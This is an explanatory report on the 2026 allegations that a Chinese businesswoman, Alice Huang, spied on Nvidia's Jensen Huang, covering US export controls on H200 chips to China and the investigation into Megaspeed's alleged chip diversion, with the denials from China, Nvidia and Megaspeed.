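# The Jensen Huang espionage allegations and the EU's Dublin AI summit of November 2026

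## Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the fight over chips for China

Nvidia is the American company that designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it and is its chief executive. In late October and early November 2026, newspapers reported that US officials believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Huang was working for Beijing, which China denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, the day before the leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. He was back in the job by 1 December.

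The businesswoman is Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data-centre company and Nvidia customer. She is not related to Jensen Huang, despite their shared surname, as Cole notes in *Who is Alice Huang?* (2026). Nvidia's sales to China had divided Washington for years, and much of the reaction to the reports about her makes sense only in light of that dispute.

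### What the chips do

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's output, and nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processor, the kind of chip Nvidia started out making, does thousands. Running the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic for every question a user asks. Large developers connect tens of thousands of these chips, and at that scale how fast a chip fetches data from its memory matters about as much as how fast it calculates.

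Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. The company designs its chips, but other companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the H200, the processor at the centre of the China dispute.

Governments treat such chips as strategic goods because computing power limits how strong a model a country's laboratories can train and how many copies they can run. Officials worry about uses including hacking and the design of biological weapons, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects both with the tightening of US rules. Chips are also easier to police than ideas and software, which can be emailed, because servers have to be physically shipped and most of the best chips come from one designer. China can build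 data centres and power plants with fewer political hurdles than the United States, Semafor observed in May 2026, but it lacks the advanced chips.

### How the export controls work

US export controls restrict which advanced chips may go to which countries, especially China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them, and a company must apply to it for a licence to ship a controlled chip to a restricted destination. The outcome depends heavily on whether officials apply a "presumption of denial", which means they start by assuming they will refuse, or "case-by-case review", which means they weigh each application on its merits.

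Whether a chip falls under the rules depends mainly on its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The bureau also looks at memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The H200's bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes a second.

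Officials then ask who will use the chip and where. For most purposes, they treat a buyer in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing as Chinese. The bureau also asks about customers who will only rent time on the hardware over the internet. This is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because identifying a chip's eventual user is harder than measuring its speed.

### From the H20 to the H200

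Washington first imposed controls on AI chips in 2022 and tightened them afterwards. Nvidia responded by designing weaker models for the Chinese market, the last of which was the H20. The Trump administration restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then began issuing licences in July. Fortune (2025) reported that a few of Nvidia's customers in China had received licences, but the company booked no H20 revenue from China that quarter. It booked about $50 million the following quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, because the large orders never came.

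Trump then allowed sales of a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X. The government would take 25 per cent, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not.

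The exporter has to meet a number of conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales to China may not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American buyers need.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States, and no financial stake in the deal, must test samples of the chips on American soil.
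- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

Because of the testing condition, the chips reach China through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, Nvidia brings them to the United States, the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them as imports, and they then go to China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which presumably explains the detour. The new policy covered only buyers inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applied to a Chinese-owned company that wanted the same chips for a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

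Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau announcement, saying that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

### What Nvidia sold

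Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that even as the rule came out, the White House adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. By May the United States had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Semafor reported in the middle of that month that no H200s had been sold. In August Nvidia still told investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

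The obstacle was now Beijing, where officials wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and withheld permission for large imports. According to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. There was clearly demand, since a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

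On 17 November Colette Kress, the Nvidia finance chief who had stepped in for Huang, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. They cannot account for most of the Hong Kong stockpile, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

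The day before, Washington had tightened the rules again, this time for chips that never enter China. Earlier controls were written for physical shipments, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in Southeast Asia. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, had called this "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, and the House of Representatives had passed his bill to end it. The November rule took effect immediately. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

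Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" there of chip diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips on to a buyer or country barred from having them. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences, Johnson reports. The rule came four days after Huang resigned, but the campaign for a similar rule began well before the affair.

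### Huang's case, and the case against it

Huang has argued for years that the controls hurt the United States. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", a remark quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that programmers write software for the chips they can get, which gives them a reason to keep buying from the same maker. Huang said that spring that Nvidia once had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market and now had none of it. In a company filing quoted by Semafor, Nvidia complained that its exclusion had helped competitors build their own base of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. Nvidia also had money at stake, as Huang has put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion.

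In July Huang took a similar position on Chinese AI models. Beijing's Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones and far cheaper, and some Trump officials and American laboratories wanted to keep such models out of the country. Huang said American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," he told Axios (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*). That put him at odds with two of Nvidia's own customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which accuse Chinese rivals of extracting capabilities from their models. Huang may well believe all of this, but he also has a commercial interest in it because he sells chips to everybody. He was fairly open about that interest, telling Axios that free AI "should be great for chips".

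His critics, many of them Republicans, argue that because Chinese laboratories lack computing power, every H200 that reaches them makes a rival stronger, no matter whose software it runs. "The joke here is, Jensen wants us to trust the CCP," said Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. By May a House committee had advanced a bill that would give lawmakers 30 days to review and block sales of key chips to China. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips after sale, and that Washington compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match its restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

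Beijing's conduct partly supports both sides. If Chinese officials ration the H200 because they fear dependence on it, Huang has a point that sales create dependence. But in July, according to a report in The Information relayed by AsiaOne, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models and should prefer Chinese processors for running them. The H200 still beats the Chinese alternatives at training, which is also the use that worries the critics most. This evidence favours the critics, because it suggests that Beijing was allowing purchases where it needed the chips while avoiding the dependence that Huang's argument relies on.

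### Huang and Trump

Huang had access to President Trump that most lobbyists lack. He had accompanied Trump on visits to the Middle East and the United Kingdom, and Semafor placed him in the president's inner circle, "to the extent any CEOs can remain there".

The trip to Beijing in May 2026 showed that Huang and Trump were close and that their closeness could be awkward. Huang had said publicly that it would be "a privilege" to go, but he and Trump had privately discussed the unwanted scrutiny that Nvidia's presence might bring, according to people cited by Semafor. The list of chief executives that circulated on the Monday before departure did not include him. On Tuesday morning Trump saw news reports of the omission, called Huang and asked him to come, a person familiar with the events told Semafor. Huang flew to Alaska and boarded Air Force One there.

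In a social media post, Trump said that Huang was on the plane and denied reports that he had not been on the guest list, as Davies recounts in *Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang to join China summit at last minute*. Nvidia said only that Huang was attending at Trump's invitation "to support America and the administration's goals". A former Taiwanese legislator thought Trump wanted Huang at the table as a bargaining chip. If so, the resulting bargain was modest, since most of the H200s were still in Hong Kong six months later.

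### The affair by date

- Late October 2026: Newspapers begin to report on the affair.
- About 8 November: Republican leaders of three House committees ask Huang to explain his dealings with Alice Huang, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026).
- By 9 November: Nvidia opens an inquiry, Cole reports.
- 12 November: Huang resigns as chief executive.
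- 13 November: EU leaders hold the Dublin AI summit.
- 16 November: The Commerce Department issues its rule on remote access to chips.
- 17 November: Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China.
- By 1 December: Huang is chief executive again.

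## What US officials are reported to have concluded

The case against Alice Huang rests almost entirely on what unnamed US officials have told newspapers, chiefly the New York Times and the Financial Times. The officials described an intelligence assessment, which is a judgement spy agencies reach from mostly secret evidence, not a charge or a court finding. The details came out over about four weeks and became more specific over time.

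### The October story

The Times first publicly linked the two Huangs in October 2025. It reported that they had socialised together and that federal investigators were looking into Megaspeed and possible exports of advanced chips to China, according to a Reuters timeline published by AsiaOne, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026).

A year later, on 29 October 2026, the Times reported in *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* that Alice Huang had developed a "close relationship" with Jensen Huang. US intelligence officials had determined that she was passing information to officials in Beijing, according to the summary in ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target Of China Spy Plot* (2026) relayed that surveillance of her had revealed the association with Nvidia's chief executive.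 *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) added that the two met several times while she was under US surveillance.

ABC's summary gives no example of the information she allegedly passed on, doesn't say when she began and names no official. Other outlets worded the central claim more weakly. In the Reuters timeline, officials "were concerned" that she was acting for Chinese intelligence. An article on ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026), described her as under investigation and said she "may have been" an agent trying to get around the export controls. Being concerned that someone is an agent is very different from having determined that she is, yet all these accounts describe the same newspaper story.

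Jensen Huang responded in an interview the same day, saying "Our relationship, our interactions, have been related to Megaspeed" and calling them "completely normal and not unusual". He said that she had left the company and that the US government had never told him of its suspicions. An Nvidia spokesperson told ABC News that Huang talks with thousands of customers' executives every year, and that if the government thought anyone was a threat to American industry, "it would let us know". Investigators who are watching someone have good reason not to warn the people she meets, which weakens this last point.

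### The November stories

By 7 November the Financial Times had reported that US intelligence believed the relationship was romantic. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* also reports that she allegedly worked for China's Ministry of State Security to help Chinese companies get AI chips that the export controls denied them. It was unclear whether the ministry had recruited her before she joined Megaspeed or only after she was already doing business with Jensen Huang.

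Hindustan Times' *US memo mentioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's ‘romantic ties’* (2026) described a US memo that mentioned the alleged romance. A day or two later, the New York Times reported that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had overseen the drafting of a classified memo in the spring of 2026 warning senior Trump administration officials that Nvidia's chief executive was in a close relationship with Alice Huang. Free Press Journal's *Classified US Memo Raises National Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, received a classified memo about the pair. All three reports may refer to the same memo.

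If the Times has the date right, officials held the suspicion at least several months before the autumn and took it seriously enough to put it in a memo for cabinet members. That rules out the sceptical theory that they came up with it in the autumn to win the argument over chip sales. But the memo records what its drafters believed, and the public has not seen the evidence behind it. If both newspapers relied on people who had read the same memo, their reports are not independent confirmations.

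The last and most specific claim came in the second half of November, when the Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from early 2025 to mid-2026. The Times based this on US intelligence reports, according to *Alice Huang was in touch with Chinese spy agency while romancing Jensen* (2026), another article on ChinaTechNews.com.

Between them, the stories claim that the two had a relationship, that she worked for Chinese intelligence, and that she obtained secrets or favours. Headlines often combine these claims, but the evidence for each is very different.

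### Whether there was a relationship

Some of the evidence is public. A photograph from the Computex trade fair in Taiwan in June 2024 shows the two together. Taiwanese television filmed them at a restaurant in Taipei on 22 May 2025, and Reuters identified her in the footage by comparing it with a photograph it had obtained separately. Tatlow (2026) notes in *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang* that The Information reported they had known each other since at least 2023. This shows only that they were acquainted for some years, and chief executives do have dinner with customers.

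The officials' word was the only evidence of the romance until 8 November, when Jensen Huang told Nvidia's employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He gave no details and did not name the woman, but much of the coverage treats the admission as confirming the officials' account. That is the natural reading, since he made it a day or so after newspapers reported an affair with Alice Huang. If she was the woman he meant, his 29 October statement that their dealings had all been related to Megaspeed was incomplete.

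The alleged affair is the best supported of the claims, but it is not in itself evidence of espionage. It matters to the security question because a secret relationship would give the other person private access to someone powerful, and possibly leverage over him.

### Whether she worked for Chinese intelligence

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. Beijing created it in 1983 by merging a Communist Party intelligence department with the police ministry's counterintelligence units. US prosecutors say its provincial departments and municipal bureaus can each run their own operations abroad. "Working for the ministry" could therefore mean that Beijing directed a plan from the start, or that a local office gathered what information it could from a well-connected businesswoman.

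Officials and newspapers have often called her an "asset", which is just as loose. Tatlow put the question to Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now runs the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He saw three possibilities:

- She was an officer of the ministry working under business cover. Mattis thought this the least likely. The ministry would probably have placed her at Megaspeed because it was already using the company, and would then have noticed the opportunity with Jensen Huang.
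- She was a willing recruit who took orders. The ministry might have directed her towards him, or she might have seen for herself how useful he could be.
- The ministry drew her in later, once the relationship had already begun.

The reported dates fit the third possibility best. She had known Jensen Huang since at least 2023, and the alleged contact with the intelligence officer began in early 2025. But these dates only reflect the contact US agencies have evidence of, and contact could have started well before then.

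Contact also does not amount to recruitment. Chinese intelligence officers do not always introduce themselves as such. In an earlier case, Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the ministry, posed as a representative of Chinese universities and invited engineers from GE Aviation and other companies to give talks in China, paying for their travel. While the guests were out at dinner, his colleagues copied the contents of the computers in their hotel rooms. Some of the guests evidently did not know they were dealing with an intelligence officer. The public lacks the important facts in Alice Huang's case, which the US agencies may have: whether she knew whom she was dealing with, what that person asked of her and whether she did it.

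Her career does not settle the matter. By Tatlow's account, she worked in journalism for about four years, at the state broadcasters Hunan TV and CCTV. She also took a master's degree in media management in Hong Kong, moved into fund management in Shanghai around 2016, and took charge of Megaspeed in 2023. The Information pointed out that she had no background in semiconductors, although Megaspeed went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment. Investors with no such background were also investing heavily in AI data centres at the time, and a job at a state broadcaster is an ordinary start for a Chinese journalist.

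### Whether she obtained secrets or favours

This is the most serious claim and has the least public evidence behind it. The October story alleged that she passed information to Beijing, but "information" could mean anything from the design of an unreleased chip to Washington political gossip. The purpose alleged in November was different. She was said to be trying to obtain restricted chips, which would have required Jensen Huang's goodwill more than his secrets.

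Nvidia denies that any secrets leaked. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that Nvidia's regional cloud customers receive "ordinary business information" and "zero information relevant to national security", as Euronews' *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. The statement covers what the company gives its customers, but not what a chief executive might say to someone in private, which Nvidia would have had difficulty knowing on 30 October.

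Tatlow writes that an asset of the ministry "may have been just one or two steps away" from Trump, since Trump and Jensen Huang often met to discuss chips. If she was an asset, that fairly describes the opportunity, but it is not evidence that anything Trump said reached her, let alone Beijing.

The alleged favours involve chips and influence. The Information reported on 10 November that the affair had facilitated shipments worth at least $7.5 billion to Chinese companies, a claim that depends on Megaspeed's business. Tatlow discusses the affair alongside Washington's relaxation of the export controls over the past year, which Jensen Huang had lobbied for. The timing is suggestive, but he had long argued for the sales in public and had an obvious commercial interest in them, so he did not need a Chinese agent to persuade him.

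In the summer of 2025 the authorities in Singapore detained Alice Huang. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, to find out whether the bureau had been involved, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026). Teter might have been doing her a favour, or he might have been doing his job, since any supplier would want to know why the police had detained an executive of a large customer and whether its own regulator was behind it. Either way, Nvidia's top lawyer knew of the detention more than a year before the company described its chief executive's dealings with her as "not unusual or unexpected". That does not contradict Jensen Huang's statement that the US government had not told him of its suspicions, because Nvidia could have learned of Singapore's suspicions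 some other way.

### Why outsiders can neither check nor dismiss the assessment

Outsiders cannot test the assessment because the agencies keep the intercepts, surveillance logs or informants' accounts behind it secret. Releasing them would show a target how to avoid being watched. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders also cannot judge whether they had read the material themselves or what they stood to gain from talking. There was a fight in Washington over chip sales to China, and officials who opposed the sales had an obvious motive to leak. It is not known whether any of the sources were such officials, and their accounts could be true even if they were.

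An analyst's judgement also loses qualifications each time it is retold. It becomes a paragraph in a memo, an official describes the memo to a reporter, and other outlets condense the reporter's story into a headline. Tatlow's article contains both a striking claim and the kind of qualification that retelling can lose. Tatlow writes near the top that the ministry "seems" to have "pulled off a massive intelligence coup", and further down that it "has not been confirmed" that Alice Huang worked for the ministry at all.

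None of this is a reason to dismiss the assessment. Sam (2026), in *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship*, correctly observes that no public evidence has established the alleged operation. But agencies with solid proof would still keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is little reason to believe or doubt the assessment.

Jensen Huang's admission is stronger evidence. Officials had said there was an affair while he and Nvidia were still describing ordinary customer meetings, and he later admitted to one. That suggests the surveillance was good, or at least that the officials had not made the story up. But the admission supports only what surveillance could observe directly. Agents can see whom a person meets, but analysts have to infer whether she is acting on a foreign government's orders, and that inference can be wrong even if the account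 of the meetings is accurate.

The Xu case shows how a court can test an espionage allegation. In 2018 a GE employee who was cooperating with the FBI lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where prosecutors had to present their evidence in court. His lawyers could challenge it and the public could read it. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Alice Huang has had no such hearing, so she has had no chance to clear herself and the officials have not had to prove their claims.

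### China's denials

China has rejected the allegations from the start. On 30 October, the day after the first Times story, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded at the daily briefing in Beijing. Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report* (2026) gives the statement in English: "The relevant report was groundless and was nothing but a smear against China."

On 9 November, after Jensen Huang had made his admission and Nvidia's board had opened an inquiry, AFP asked China's Foreign Ministry about the affair again. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun first noted that the ministry had already responded, according to its official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). "The so-called Chinese spy allegation is groundless," he then said, in the translation in Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).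 "It is nothing but a smear against China." For "groundless", Guo used a Chinese idiom that literally means chasing the wind and clutching at shadows, as quoted by 王 (2026) in *外交部回应涉英伟达相关问题*.

Three days later another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the United States should not concoct a "spy narrative" or use one as an excuse for a technology blockade, according to *中 외교부 “美, 이른바 ‘스파이 서사’ 조작·기술 봉쇄 핑계 삼지 말라”* (2026), from the Korean service of China's state radio, CRI. This reply was more substantial than the first two because it offered a motive for the allegation. By then the Democratic leaders in both houses of Congress were pressing for tighter control of chip exports, according to AsiaOne, although that debate was older than the affair.

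The October and November denials are flat and general. Guo did not say who Alice Huang was, whether she had ever dealt with the Ministry of State Security or why US officials might have been mistaken about her. A government would issue much the same denial whether or not she was its agent, so the denials are weak evidence of her innocence and their vagueness is not evidence of guilt.

### Alice Huang's response and legal position

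Alice Huang has said nothing in public, and no lawyer appears to have made a public statement on her behalf. She did not answer ABC News in October. In November Newsweek tried without success to reach her on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and Megaspeed, her former company, did not answer a phone call or an email. Her whereabouts are unknown, and she has not appeared in public since 8 November. Megaspeed eventually promised to cooperate with US authorities, according to Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026).

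Her silence is weak evidence about whether the allegation is true. A lawyer would probably tell anyone in her position to say nothing while investigators in two countries were looking at her former company. She may also not be free to speak. If she is in China, the authorities there have an interest in what she says, whether the allegation is true or false.

There is no public report of a charge against her in the United States or Singapore. US prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until they make an arrest, so a secret one could exist. The nearest thing to legal action against her is the detention in Singapore in 2025. Bloomberg also reported that the US Justice Department eventually asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to pause its own case on Megaspeed. Prosecutors sometimes do this to keep another agency from interfering with a criminal investigation. If that was the reason here,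 it would point to an active criminal inquiry into the company, which would not amount to a case against the alleged Chinese agent.

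## Megaspeed and the question of chips reaching China

Megaspeed buys servers containing Nvidia chips, puts them in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and rents out their computing power. By late 2025 it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in the region. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company on suspicion that some of its chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

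### Who owns and runs the company

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to Liang (2026) in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. 7Road is a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of the first New York Times investigation. In 2023 Megaspeed split from 7Road, took its present name and began buying chips, which is why some press accounts date it to that year.

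Ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, a company that bears Alice Huang's Chinese name, in March 2023. That November, a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all of Megaspeed. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both and signs as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive. Liang reports that his whereabouts are unclear, and when the Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm. Drawing on the Times investigation, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that its chief executive, whom he called James Tan, lived in Shanghai. Cotton (2025) does not say how the Times established this.

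A director does not have to be an owner, so Tan's name on the register does not show who ultimately controls Megaspeed or whether it counts as a Chinese buyer under the export controls.

Alice Huang's role is also disputed. According to Liang, she was formally a director and managing director from March to November 2023. But a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, published by the Department of Justice (2026), describes her as chief executive when their agents interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, but did not answer when the Straits Times asked what she had been doing there until then. Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, reportedly told a White House official in the summer of 2026 that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out. If the departments have her title right, she was still running Megaspeed, or at least presenting herself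 that way, a year and a half after her directorship ended.

### How many chips it bought

The published figures cover different periods and count different things. Most of them go back to the New York Times or Bloomberg:

- $2 billion: The Times reported this in October 2025 for the purchases Megaspeed made soon after it split from 7Road. Cotton's letter puts the sales at nearly 2 per cent of the supplier's worldwide data-centre sales the year before.
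- $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips: Bloomberg calculated this from customs data in December 2025, as relayed in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). It covers imports by Megaspeed and its affiliates from 2023 to November 2025, and Bloomberg gave it as a minimum.
- More than $4.8 billion: The Times reported this on 8 November 2026 for purchases since June 2024. It has spread through a letter from senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that cites the newspaper.
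- $787 million: This is Bloomberg's figure for 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing in November 2025 alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays it.

These figures overlap, so adding them would count many chips twice. The $4.6 billion figure is the most useful because it comes with a method, a period and a chip count. It works out at about $34,000 a chip, which is plausible for such hardware.

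Two larger figures are harder to reconcile with the other totals. Some press reports say that Megaspeed bought 240,000 chips. If those chips cost $4.8 billion, the price was $20,000 each, far below the roughly $45,000 implied by the Malaysian records for the GB300. The count could be right if it includes purchases that the customs totals missed. The Information's figure of at least $7.5 billion in shipments to Chinese companies is higher than any of the totals for Megaspeed's purchases. Either Megaspeed bought much more than the Times and Bloomberg found, or The Information's figure includes other companies' shipments.

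### How diversion works, and how it differs from renting

Chip diversion through a third country takes four steps:

1. A company registered outside China orders servers. Until November 2026 a seller generally needed no US licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another restricted country.
2. The order goes through a server maker or a reseller, so Nvidia may never deal with the final user. Megaspeed bought mostly through the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware names that arm as Aivres Systems, of California, and also places Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix in the chain.
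3. The servers arrive at a warehouse or data centre, which the paperwork gives as their final destination.
4. Someone sends them on to China, perhaps under a false description or through another shell company. US rules follow the chip, so this step requires an American licence even if everyone involved is Malaysian or Chinese.

An honest data-centre company also goes through the first three steps, so large purchases through intermediaries are not proof of diversion. But US prosecutors allege that smugglers have used this method. They have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the departments' joint statement. In the best-known case, they accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of routing servers worth $2.5 billion to China through a sham company in South-East Asia, Fortune (2026) reported. Liaw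 has pleaded not guilty.

With remote use, the servers stay outside China. An engineer in Shanghai sends data and instructions over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, where the chips train a model that the engineer then downloads. A Chinese laboratory can get much the same model this way as it would from smuggled chips, but the United States keeps more control because Malaysian officials can inspect the servers and the operator can cut the customer off.

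This kind of renting was generally lawful when Megaspeed built up its business. The November restriction on remote access, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to Chinese companies. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

Megaspeed's suppliers could also have broken the older rules without any chip leaving Malaysia. They would have needed a licence to sell to the company if its headquarters were in China, as Cotton's account of its executives might suggest. The question of who owns Megaspeed could therefore decide a legal case.

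### The evidence for diversion

The first Times investigation reported that Megaspeed had sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to Cherney, writing for Reuters. It also said that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Unused chips are suspicious because they lose value quickly and earn nothing. But these may just have been stored until a building or power supply was ready, and they were still in Malaysia.

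Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation found that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than appeared to be in use, according to Crypto News Navigator. An investor presentation from 2024 said, in Mandarin, that Nvidia's cloud partners had built their largest cluster "in a specific area", without naming it. Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed. It claimed to have staff in South-East Asia and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia processors. The advertisements suggest that a business in China had access to such chips or expected to get it, but the chips need not have been in China, because engineers in Shanghai could do much of this work remotely.

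In November 2026 Bloomberg added three findings that bear on how well anyone had checked. The first was the $787 million of GB300 imports, which arrived five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components, but 17,544 chips at about $45,000 each are hard to explain as spares. A server maker might have delivered an order placed before the ban, or Megaspeed might have bought from a seller Nvidia did not control, but neither would show that the chips went on to China.

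Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they had. At $34,000 each, the 50,000 uncounted chips would be worth about $1.7 billion. An inspector relying on Nvidia's count could have found every chip included in it without noticing if the uncounted ones were missing, though the error does not mean that they are.

Third, Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators during its inspections, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. The operators may have been protecting a customer or may have misunderstood the question, but if they were right, Nvidia's description of its own checks was wrong. This is the most damaging of the three findings for Nvidia, because its defence relies on those checks.

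Jensen Huang has since acknowledged to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China, but says Nvidia did not know (Gioino, 2026, *Troubling and potentially telling*). Chips have reached China by many routes, so the admission does not by itself implicate Megaspeed.

### What Megaspeed and Nvidia answer

Megaspeed issued its main denial on 23 December 2025, in response to Bloomberg's first investigation. It said there was "no evidence" that it had broken export rules or illegally transferred chips, and accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect insinuations". China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company still stood by the statement almost a year later. Megaspeed said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites or reviewed its business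 over six months, and that these investigations had confirmed its innocence.

The Malaysian part of the claim has some support. The ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations so far, and asked for any credible information. But the American inspection did not clear the company. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after agents from the bureau visited Megaspeed in June 2025, though the agents may have found no proof of diversion that day.

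Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm. Tan said on 12 November 2026 that the firm would inventory all of Megaspeed's graphics processors and independently verify the company's compliance with the export controls. Three days later Megaspeed again denied breaking the law, in a statement to the Associated Press that 黃 (2026) relayed in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. A full inventory is the right way to answer the allegation, but one that Megaspeed pays for will persuade few people unless the lawyers publish it and let others check it.

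Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the hardware Bloomberg had been unable to locate. It did not say how many chips the warehouses held.

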